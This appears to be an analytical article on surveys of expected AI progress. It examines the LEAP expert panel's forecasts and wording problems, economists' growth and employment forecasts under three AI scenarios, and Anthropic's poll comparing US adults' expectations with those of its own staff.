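The institute did not report a figure for 2031, but the experts' conditional dates (25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065) imply an overall chance of roughly 5% to 8%. A gamma curve, the kind that AI Impacts fits to its survey answers, passes almost exactly through all three points if it starts at the time of the survey. It gives a conditional chance of 6% by the end of 2031, or 5% overall after multiplying by 0.8. Spreading the first 25% evenly over the years to 2039 gives 8% overall.

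The curve through LEAP's medians gives an 8% chance by 2033, close to the typical respondent's 10% for high-level machine intelligence by the same year in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The survey's one-in-five chance by 2031 seems much higher than LEAP's figure, even though high-level machine intelligence is a harder milestone, but it is an average across respondents.

The institute's summary defines AGI in two ways. The main text requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit. A footnote describes the first year in which a commercial system beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote sets a higher standard for each task, but it has no cost limit and does not require success in every occupation. The main text is the better guide to what members were forecasting, because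 it gives the criteria alongside the exact question.

The condition that half the panel must agree could also delay the date. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 may answer 2048 if they think sceptical panel members will take three years to accept it. The date could instead be earlier if an impressive system convinces them even though it doesn't quite meet the definition.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much such wording can matter. It concerns an earlier question that asked members to predict what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of progress by 2030. The institute at first presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, that 70% of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and that 20% would report it even if it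 didn't. The share they should predict is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%, two and a half times their probability of rapid progress. The AGI question avoids this particular distortion because it asks for the probability of a majority rather than a predicted share.

### Uncertain people who disagree

For many quantities, such as the share of taxi rides in self-driving cars, LEAP asks each member for three numbers: a median, a value they think has a 25% chance of being too high, and one with a 25% chance of being too low. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three numbers and combine the curves. They can then split the total variation into two parts:

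total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of the people's central forecasts

Suppose one expert expects AI to handle 10% of some activity and another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 100. Both forecasts are ten points from the average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. Each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between them therefore contribute equally to the total variance.

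LEAP's overall split is almost as even, at 49% uncertainty and 51% disagreement, but it varies by topic. In the forecasts for 2030, uncertainty accounts for 53% of the split on self-driving taxi trips but only 41% on the share of new-drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs. Experts are therefore somewhat surer of their own views on drug sales, and further apart from one another.

If debate or new evidence led all the experts to the same central forecast, the combined standard deviation would fall by only about 30%, because each expert would still be uncertain. This calculation relies on assumptions about the probabilities each person would assign to outcomes outside the range they gave, and very unlikely outcomes can have a large effect on variance.

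### How views have moved

In the spring of 2026 the institute repeated a question from the first wave for the first time, asking how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale to rank inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The table shows the average expected level among people who answered both times.

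| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, halving the gap between the two groups. Superforecasters had most often chosen level 7 as the most likely outcome, but by the spring they most often chose level 8. The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

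Some participants changed their answers by more than these averages suggest. Although 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. A survey with a new sample each time would have shown only the small average rise.

Sarma and colleagues hope repeated questions will help distinguish real changes of mind from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. Two answers per person aren't enough for either. Someone who moved up a level may have learned something or just forgotten what they said nine months earlier. A third answer would help, because someone who has really changed their mind should stay near their new position.

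The question is also about social impact, so it is only indirect evidence of how much members have changed their predicted dates for capabilities. But the superforecasters' shift is consistent with their other answers. In the first four waves, when the two groups differed, experts usually expected more progress. In spring 2026, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both eight-hour tasks and AGI.

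The public has remained more cautious. Murphy and colleagues compared experts and members of the public in pairs, using questions where an answer clearly implied faster or slower progress. The expert expected faster progress 16% more often than chance would predict. The difference is fairly modest, and many members of the public expect faster progress than many experts do.

### Reasons for fast and slow forecasts

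Experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words of explanation in the first three waves. Much of their disagreement is about whether today's kind of AI can keep improving or whether it lacks something essential. The second wave asked members to predict what share of the panel's experts would consider each of seven weaknesses serious at the end of 2030:

| Weakness | Median expert's prediction |
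|---|---|
| Knowing its own limits and continuing to learn | 55% |
| Applying knowledge to unfamiliar situations | 50% |
| Acting in the physical world | 50% |
| Making things up | 35% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% |
| Working with other AI systems | 30% |
| Long-term memory | 20% |

People who expected few of AI's weaknesses to last thought more computing power, data and tools would fix most of them. They pointed out that models had recently become much better at reasoning and less likely to make things up. Even many pessimists agreed that problems with memory could be solved, and mainly disputed how soon and how completely.

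Few members were optimistic about the first weakness in the table, which is that models often can't recognise their own errors or teach themselves a new skill. Several saw no clear way to train models to do so. Some also thought that the weaknesses were connected and that fixing them would require a new design. Kokotajlo answers a similar objection by saying that automated research would find the missing breakthroughs, but LEAP's sceptics doubt that AI can get far enough to do that research.

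There was a similar disagreement about mathematics. Optimists cited AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and noted that computers can check proofs, which makes mathematics suitable for training by trial and error. A mathematician on the panel replied that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon using known methods, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium Prize Problem without solving it. Another member argued that training a model to surpass the best people may differ from training it to match them, because someone must first create suitable problems and rewards.

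The two sides also relied on different evidence. On the Millennium Prize question, optimists often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Pessimists cited the view of the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, that AI was still very far from contributing anything serious to them. They also used the historical rate of one solution in 25 years, which most optimists ignored or considered irrelevant now that AI could help. The past rate is a sensible starting point, but it comes entirely from people working without capable AI, so it should count for less as AI gets better at research mathematics.

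Some members who forecast slow change accepted that AI capabilities would improve quickly but expected delays elsewhere. The median expert predicted that AI-discovered drugs would account for only 5% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2030, and all three groups gave similar figures. A drug typically takes more than ten years to gain approval, so even a very promising drug discovered in 2027 would probably not reach patients by 2031. For 2040, the median rose to 25% among experts and 45% among superforecasters, but only 15% among the public. Superforecasters were unusually optimistic on this question. Some members with high forecasts thought one or two extremely successful drugs could dominate sales.

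Panel members also disagreed about money and electricity. The median expert predicted that AI would use 7% of US electricity in 2030, and that the world's largest data centres would have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts, up from 36 in 2024. Members with high forecasts for electricity use thought that competition between companies and countries would keep construction going, and that more efficient chips would just lead people to use more AI. Those with low forecasts doubted that AI companies could keep losing so much money, and expected delays in getting permits and power lines.

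## Three scenarios for 2030 and what economists expect of them

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, also covered AI as a whole. Members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and predicted which one the panel would consider the best fit. In a later study, economists and other groups read the same descriptions and were asked how each scenario would affect growth and employment.

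### What AI can do in each scenario

| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems | Automated laboratories help people improve solar cells or fusion parts quickly | Cuts years of research to months, weeks or days |
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person about eight hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
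| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Working alone | Assistant's tasks of up to an hour | Business projects lasting several days | Runs a publishing company as well as a very good chief executive |
| Household robots | Load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
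| Self-driving cars | Still can't drive everywhere | Go anywhere a human driver can | Are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |

An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than a professional's 2025 pay for the same working time. It counts even if regulation or habit prevents people from using it.

Each scenario combines abilities that may advance at different rates. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026, so AI may soon meet the slow scenario's standard for software, but robots could take much longer. If AI reaches the rapid standard in software by 2030 but only the slow standard in housework, experts could reasonably disagree about which scenario fits best.

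### What the 23% figure measures

Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. But the experts had been predicting what share of the panel would choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) compared this to an election, where a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

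Suppose a forecaster thinks the rapid scenario has a 10% chance, and expects some panel members to misjudge whatever happens:

| What happens | Forecaster's probability | Panel choosing slow | Panel choosing moderate | Panel choosing rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 40% | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Moderate progress | 50% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Rapid progress | 10% | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| **Average share to expect** | | **38.5%** | **42.5%** | **19%** |

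The last figure is 0.4 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.1 × 70% = 19%, nearly twice the forecaster's own probability.

Converting the published 23% into a probability of rapid progress requires knowing how reliable members expected the panel to be. If they expected 90% of the panel to recognise rapid progress and nobody to report it by mistake, a 23% share implies a probability of about 26%. If they instead expected 20% to report it by mistake, the same share implies a probability of 4%.

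The best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the forum writer titotal, gives the example of a forecaster who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. Under LEAP's scoring rule, which squares errors, this forecaster should predict a share of about 35%. If the rule used the absolute error instead, the best prediction would be 20%.

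Few members are likely to have worked this out. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, later said he had misread the question. Some members probably gave the probability of rapid progress and others the share of votes, so the 23% may be a mixture of the two.

LEAP's organisers corrected their report and forum announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. They defended the unusual question because they can score predictions about votes in 2030, when people may still disagree about which scenario came true. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but they could also ask for probabilities, as titotal recommended. The corrected report is accurate but still lacks those probabilities, because the survey didn't ask for them.

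Bouchard first objected that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress. The survey has no option for stagnation, and offering three ambitious scenarios may lead people to treat the slowest as a minimum. At the time, the Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032.

One of the report's authors replied that the slow scenario is also the best match for any slower outcome, and that some panel members thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Someone who expects stagnation can therefore choose "slow", but the descriptions could still have influenced people's expectations. To test that, the organisers would need to give some members a version that includes stagnation and compare the answers.

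Bouchard gave an extreme example of how much presentation can matter. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered with odds and saw examples of other rare events. The report's author attributed the gap to the special difficulty of estimating very small probabilities. The LEAP scenarios are not that unlikely, so any effect of presentation on their estimates should be much smaller.

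### The probabilities each group gave

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, improved the question by asking for the probability that each of the same scenarios would be an expert panel's *most common* choice. The forecaster in the example above would now answer 10% for the rapid scenario, because it would be the most common choice only if it happened. The answer still depends on the panel's judgement, but much less than a predicted share does.

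The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public recruited through an online survey platform. Most of the economists had published on AI, growth or technology.

Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those on the original list, and only two came from the group of especially well-known economists. Giving more weight to under-represented regions and levels of experience made little difference to the results.

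| Group | Slow: median (average) | Moderate: median (average) | Rapid: median (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38% (39%) | 50% (47%) | 10% (14%) |
| AI experts | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Superforecasters | 41% (45%) | 46% (42%) | 10% (13%) |
| Public | 30% (41%) | 45% (41%) | 19% (18%) |

On average, economists gave a 61% chance that AI in 2030 would look most like the moderate or rapid scenario. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a 17% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

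The survey showed respondents preliminary results from LEAP's first wave, in which experts expected about 22% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. This may have moved some answers towards 22%, although most groups' answers were well below that.

The public gave the rapid scenario the highest median probability of the four groups, although in LEAP's first three waves it usually expected slower progress than experts did. One possible reason is that people who are unsure tend to spread their probability evenly. Someone with no opinion might give each of the three scenarios 33%, far more than any group gave the rapid one. LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks had no set of options to divide probability among, and the public's median date was seven years later than the experts'.

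### Growth and employment

The next table gives median forecasts. The first figure in each cell is the overall forecast, which accounts for every possibility, and the second is the forecast if the rapid scenario happens. Labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | Annual growth, 2025–2029 | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, start of 2030 | Participation, start of 2050 |
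|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61% / 59% | 58% / 55% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61% / 60% | 60% / 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62% / 59% | 58% / 55% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62% / 61% | 60% / 58% |

Economists expect labour force participation to fall even with slow AI progress, mostly because the population is ageing. Their median forecast for the start of 2030 is 61.5% in the slow scenario and 59.3% in the rapid one. That 2.2-point difference is roughly six million people, given about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over. For 2050 the difference is 4.2 points, or about 11 million people.

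The same economists expect unemployment of only 6% in 2030 under the rapid scenario, compared with 5% overall. People who give up looking for work leave the labour force and no longer count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate could stay fairly low even if AI pushed many people out of work.

Economists expect the most growth in jobs such as personal care and health care, and the largest declines among clerks and machine operators. Their ranking barely changed when they assumed rapid AI progress. This is surprising, because in the rapid scenario AI outperforms every paralegal, bookkeeper and call-centre worker. Economists seem to expect employers to be slow to use AI that could replace those workers.

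The economists also see a small chance of much greater disruption than their median forecasts suggest. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges of possible outcomes and found about a 14% chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050 if progress is rapid.

### Why large advances lead to modest growth

Economists expect growth of only 2.5% mainly because they don't think the scenarios differ very much in their effect on the economy. Their median growth forecasts to 2030 are 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives:

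0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

If the chance of the rapid scenario rose from 14% to 50% and the other two scenarios kept their relative weights, the result would be only 2.8%.

The dates make the effect look even smaller, because the scenarios describe AI at the *end* of 2030, while the growth forecast covers the five years to the *start* of 2030. If the most powerful systems arrive in 2029 or 2030, they will have little or no time to affect the average. The figures for 2025 to 2029 are therefore a poor guide to what economists think such systems could eventually do.

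Adoption also takes time. The economists most often explained their modest forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They estimate that generative AI will assist 10% of US work hours at the start of 2030, or 24% if progress is rapid, up from about 3% in 2024. If an assisted hour produces 25% more, an assumption chosen only for illustration, the extra use would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, or one point if progress is rapid. This calculation leaves out work that AI does on its own, which could matter a great deal in the rapid scenario.

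Economists also said that problems such as trade wars, lower immigration, and shortages of chips and electricity could cancel out some of the gains. Some thought very rapid progress could itself reduce growth by causing unrest or driving people out of the workforce.

The economists in the study may be counting on AI to prevent most of the slowdown in growth that other forecasters expect. Their forecast of 2.5% a year is close to the 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, while eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected put growth between 1.9% and 2.1% a year for 2025 to 2029.

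Timing and slow adoption explain much less of the forecasts for 2045 to 2049. Even if AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks by the end of 2030, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year about 15 to 20 years later. That is below the 4.1% average from 1951 to 1973, although the population was growing faster then.

Economic theory allows for much lower or higher figures. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks it can affect are low in value or hard to automate reliably. Other economists argue that growth could accelerate sharply if AI can do both production and research, since a larger economy could build more AI and develop new ideas faster. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of such "explosive" growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human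 labour.

One reason for lower growth is that the parts of the economy that AI can't speed up would eventually hold back the rest. The economists' forecasts fit this, since in the rapid scenario they expect care and service work to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050. But robots in that scenario can clean, cook and repair things in any home, so the forecast is hard to explain unless customers strongly prefer people or robots remain scarce.

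The survey may also have made the forecasts too conservative. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that it displayed historical data prominently, which could have kept answers close to past growth rates. Those rates are a sensible starting point for forecasting the effects of ordinary technologies, but they come from periods without machines that could do most human work.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

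Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in economists' forecasts into four parts. The figures below are for growth to 2030:

| Source of variation | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rapid scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |
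| How the economy responds, given the scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |

The figures in the right-hand column contradict Cunningham, because nearly all the disagreement is about how a given level of AI progress would affect the economy. The figures in the left-hand column are much larger, so most of the variation comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. In LEAP's early waves, by contrast, uncertainty and disagreement were about equal. Economists disagree more about the distant future, and for participation in 2050 their differences over AI's effects make up 40% of the variation.

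Economists' disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is explains little of their disagreement about growth, largely because their growth forecasts for the three scenarios are close together. An economist at the lower quartile gives the rapid scenario a 7% chance, and one at the upper quartile gives it 20%. Because the rapid scenario adds only about one percentage point to growth, that difference changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. The middle half of economists' overall forecasts spans a full point, from 2.0% to 3.0%.

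The method could hide some disagreement about AI because it treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so differences over which of those is more likely count as differences over economics. The effect is probably small. Raising the chance of slow progress from 17% to 60%, and lowering the chance of moderate progress to match, reduces the growth forecast by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

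The rapid scenario is a bigger problem because it is open-ended. One person may imagine AI that only just meets the description, while another imagines something far more powerful. If they forecast 3% and 10% growth, the method counts this as a disagreement about economics, even though they are imagining different AI systems. Karger and colleagues think such differences had little influence, because respondents interpreted the scenarios in broadly similar ways in their written explanations. But few respondents held the most extreme views about AI, so the result may not apply to arguments between economists and people who expect superintelligence soon.

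LEAP's members answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and the results support the main finding. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the larger study, but both groups of economists forecast growth of 2.5% a year to 2030.

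## What US adults expect, compared with an AI company's staff

The economists in Karger and colleagues' study disagreed mainly about AI's economic effects, but the public and the people who build AI disagree about what it will be able to do. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic employees mostly the same questions. The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, published the study in October 2026. In it, 39% of the adults and 91% of the employees expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

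### The two polls

The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August 2026. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff, from every department, between 9 and 12 August. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study and its appendix, describes the method. Morning Consult used an online panel that people choose to join, then weighted the answers by age, gender, race, education, region and household income. Weighting can't add adults who don't use the internet or correct for other differences between panel members and everyone else. Anthropic did not weight its staff's answers.

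Both groups predicted when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level discovery. The question was about what would be technically possible, not whether any company would use AI that way. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* is one of several reports that blur this distinction. It states that 91% of staff expect AI to make such a discovery by 2030, not just to be able to make one.

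The table also includes figures from two press reports, TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* and, for unemployment, IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. The last three rows cover only employed adults.

| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
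| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will never be able to do the task | 19% to 40%, depending on the task | 2% at most |
| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI could do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| US unemployment in 2030 | Most say about 8% or less | Most say above 12% |

### Similar views of today's AI

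US adults and the AI company's staff gave similar answers about what AI can do now, especially on the harder tasks. Both groups may overestimate AI's ability to carry out whole scientific studies, because models did badly when METR had them design evaluations of AI systems.

Roughly three quarters of both US adults and the company's staff think AI can't yet produce a study on its own, but the two groups disagree about how soon it will. Among adults, the share who expect AI to be able to do this by 2027 is 13 points higher than the share who think it already can. Among staff, the difference is about 65 points. So of those who think AI can't do it yet, about one in six adults expect it to be able to by 2027, compared with nearly nine in ten staff.

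TecnoAndroid argues that better access to AI can't fully explain the gap, because it should also make staff rate today's systems more highly. That is reasonable, but access could also affect expectations by showing staff how quickly each model improves on the last. Someone who has used several generations of a model, including unreleased ones, could agree with an outsider about the current model and still predict much faster progress.

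Anthropic's staff have seen rapid change at work. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises a companion article on employment at Anthropic, which the company published the same day. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were logging six times as many working hours as its employees. Staff in non-technical jobs each used AI for coding about twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month in May 2026. The share of technical hires who were junior fell from 27% to 9%.

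Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, who co-wrote the study, estimates that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. If so, its staff may be describing what other workers will see later. But Anthropic does an unusual amount of programming, where AI is strongest, and it can reorganise more easily than a hospital or a builder. Even at Anthropic, the agents spent 80% of their time waiting for people to reply, so they did much less work than their logged hours suggest.

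The groups also differ in how much time they say AI saves them now, which can happen even when people agree about what AI can do. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% say that a task well suited to AI, such as summarising a document, takes a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff.

### How much using AI explains

People who use AI more expect more from it. Among adults who regularly use it at work, 56% think it will be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks in 2030, compared with 28% of those who have never tried it and 96% of Anthropic staff.

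Expectations also vary by occupation. Workers in skilled trades, production and transport expect AI to be able to do the smallest share of their jobs. Those in computing, engineering and science put the share at 33%, and regular AI users in those fields put it at 40%. Comparing Anthropic staff with this last group, whose jobs and habits are more like theirs, still leaves a gap of 35 percentage points, down from 47.

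A technical job and regular use of AI therefore seem to account for only about a quarter of the gap. This estimate may be too low, because "regular use" covers anything from a few questions a day to managing a team of agents, and Anthropic gives its staff larger budgets for AI. It may also be too high, because people who already think AI is useful are more likely to use it, so using AI may not be what raises their expectations.

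### Reading the 39%

The 39% is a share of people, not a probability. Neither poll asked how likely a Nobel-level discovery was. Someone who thinks there is a 55% chance of one by 2030 and someone who is certain of it will probably both answer "by 2030", while someone who puts the chance at 45% will choose a later date.

A very large gap in shares can therefore come from a smaller gap in beliefs. Suppose people answer "by 2030" whenever they think it more likely than not, and that the probabilities within each group follow a bell curve:

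| Spread within each group (standard deviation) | Typical US adult's probability | Typical employee's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 47% | 63% |
| 20 percentage points | 44% | 77% |

Both rows produce the survey's shares of 39% and 91%, which are 52 points apart, but the gap between the two groups' typical members is 16 points in one row and 33 in the other. Because respondents didn't state probabilities, we can't tell which row is closer to the truth, or score their answers as LEAP members' forecasts can be scored.

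The 39% also leaves out adults who answered "don't know". Each question's results exclude these answers, which made up between 12% and 21% of the total, depending on the question. When they are included, between 31% and 34% of all the adults surveyed expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option, which may have pushed some unsure employees into choosing a date.

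Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, and the share rose five points to 44%. That rise is too large to be sampling error in polls of this size, although the people on an opt-in panel can change from month to month. This answer also changed more than any other, so it exaggerates how far opinion shifted overall. The growth rate calculated from the adults' answers barely changed.

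### From answers to growth rates

To get that growth rate, the authors put each person's answers into an economic model that Anthropic had published in September. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* describes the model, which treats every job as a bundle of tasks. AI can leave a task unchanged, help a person do it, or take it over, and it can create new tasks for people. Respondents supply five inputs:

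- how much AI will be able to do
- how widely people will use it
- how much it will do on its own
- how much time it will save
- how hard it will be for people who lose their jobs to find new ones

The model produces a separate growth rate for each respondent. The median projected growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% among US adults and 17.1% among staff. The US economy grew by 2.2% last year. It would double in about 32 years at that rate, in 13 years at 5.4%, and in less than four and a half years at 17.1%.

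A much cruder calculation than Anthropic's shows how fairly ordinary differences of opinion can lead to such different growth rates:

working time saved = share of work AI can do × share of that work where people use it × time saved when they do

If AI can do 40% of work, people use it for 50% of that, and it cuts the time needed by 50%, it saves 10% of all working time. The same hours then produce 11% more. If AI can do 80% of work, people use it for 75% of that, and it cuts the time needed by 75%, it saves 45% of working time and output rises by 82%. Spread over four years, these gains in output are 2.7% and 16% a year. Each assumption in the second case is at most twice the matching one in the first, but the total gain in output is more than seven times as large.

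*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* attributes the largest part of the growth gap to beliefs about how much time AI saves on ordinary work, which the groups already disagree about from experience. The headline contrast over Nobel-level discoveries explains less of the difference between the two growth rates.

These growth rates are higher than respondents themselves would forecast. When Karger and colleagues asked the US public directly, the median forecast for the late 2040s was only 4.5% a year, even with rapid AI progress. The two samples differ, but the most likely explanation is that people don't work out what their views on AI imply for the economy, or don't accept the assumptions used in the model to calculate this.

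The median employee's answers imply annual growth of more than 15% by 2030, which is faster than in any of the three scenarios Anthropic used to illustrate the model. Anthropic says these scenarios are not forecasts. According to Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?*, annual growth in the most extreme one could eventually reach 15%, and Anthropic thought this would probably require AI that improves itself and very rapid adoption.

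The growth figures also come from only part of the survey sample. Morning Consult asked only half of the adults about 2030, and only 3,259 of those answered every question needed for the model. This excludes anyone who said "don't know" to any of those questions, and these people may well expect less from AI.

Staff and the public seem to reason alike about unemployment. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the strength of the link is nearly the same. The authors conclude that the groups differ only in their expectations of AI, not in their theories of the labour market. The data fit that conclusion, but they also fit the explanation that some people tend to choose high numbers on any question about AI. That tendency would produce a similar link in both groups even if respondents had no theory of the labour market.

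### Anthropic's interest in the answers

The value of AI companies like Anthropic, and of their employees' shares, depends heavily on what people expect AI to do. People who expect AI to stall are also less likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and less likely to stay. That is partly why at most 2% of staff say AI will never be able to do a given task. Colleagues also talk to one another, so the 1,334 employees' answers are far from independent.

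Self-interest doesn't fully explain the staff's answers, though. Most expect US unemployment to be about three times its current 4.2%, a forecast unlikely to help sell a product. They are more optimistic about their own employer, which 95% expect to have more employees within a year.

In September, 23,075 visitors from 146 countries answered a shorter version of the questions on the Anthropic Institute's website. Their answers implied growth of 12.5% in 2030, which is closer to the staff figure than to the US public's. The visitors chose to take an AI company's quiz, and some may work in the industry, so they don't represent the world's public. But their answers suggest that strong interest in AI goes with high expectations even among people outside Anthropic.

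The AI Futures Project now expects faster progress than Anthropic's staff did in August. The median employee said then that AI already did 51% of the work needed to build a leading model, and expected it to do 80% by the end of 2027 and 95% by the end of 2030, leaving 5% to people. The AI Futures Project expects an AI that makes all human researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027.

### Other polls on what AI can do

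The wording of questions about AI capabilities affects the public's answers as much as it does experts'. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025 for *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026). Three quarters said that AI was already at least as good as people at research, compared with the quarter of adults who told Morning Consult that it could produce a whole scientific study. The YouGov question listed research among 14 workplace tasks, and many people probably took "research" to mean looking things up.

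In another survey, Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 users of its Claude chatbot how much of their work AI could do now and in 12 months. About 33% of users said AI could do 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60% to 90%, and 4% said all of them. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* overstates the result, because these groups add up to half of the users only by including people who said AI could do as little as 30% of their tasks.

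Expectations for the following year were much higher. More than a third of users expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within 12 months, according to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year*. Only 5% of US workers expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their work even by 2030. The thresholds are not identical, but the contrast shows that users of a leading AI system can expect much more of AI than workers in general do. People with at least 15 years' experience put AI's current share about ten points lower than those in their first year of work. This may be because senior jobs involve more judgement, or because experienced workers notice more of AI's mistakes.

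In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People's memories of their past expectations are unreliable, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded at the time.

### Expecting progress without welcoming it

Polls on whether AI will be good for society measure something different from forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Someone can expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and dread it, or doubt that it ever will and be delighted with the AI available now. Reports often call people "optimistic" or "pessimistic" about AI without specifying whether they were asked about its capabilities or its effect on society.

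Pew Research Center (2025) found that 56% of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The 2024 survey covered 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts, according to *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026). WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts who work with it* describes the experts as people who work with, research or produce AI.

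The public seems to expect large effects from AI, as the experts do, but to like the prospect much less. On LEAP's Technological Richter Scale, the public's average rating of AI's importance by 2040 was less than one level below the experts'.

The experts were also less likely to expect job losses. According to CoinGeek's *Pew Research data reveals truth about AI usage* (2025), 39% of them expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 64% of the public. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, staff expected higher unemployment than other workers did. One reason may be that Pew's experts were a much broader group than one company's employees. Another may be that AI improved considerably between the two surveys.

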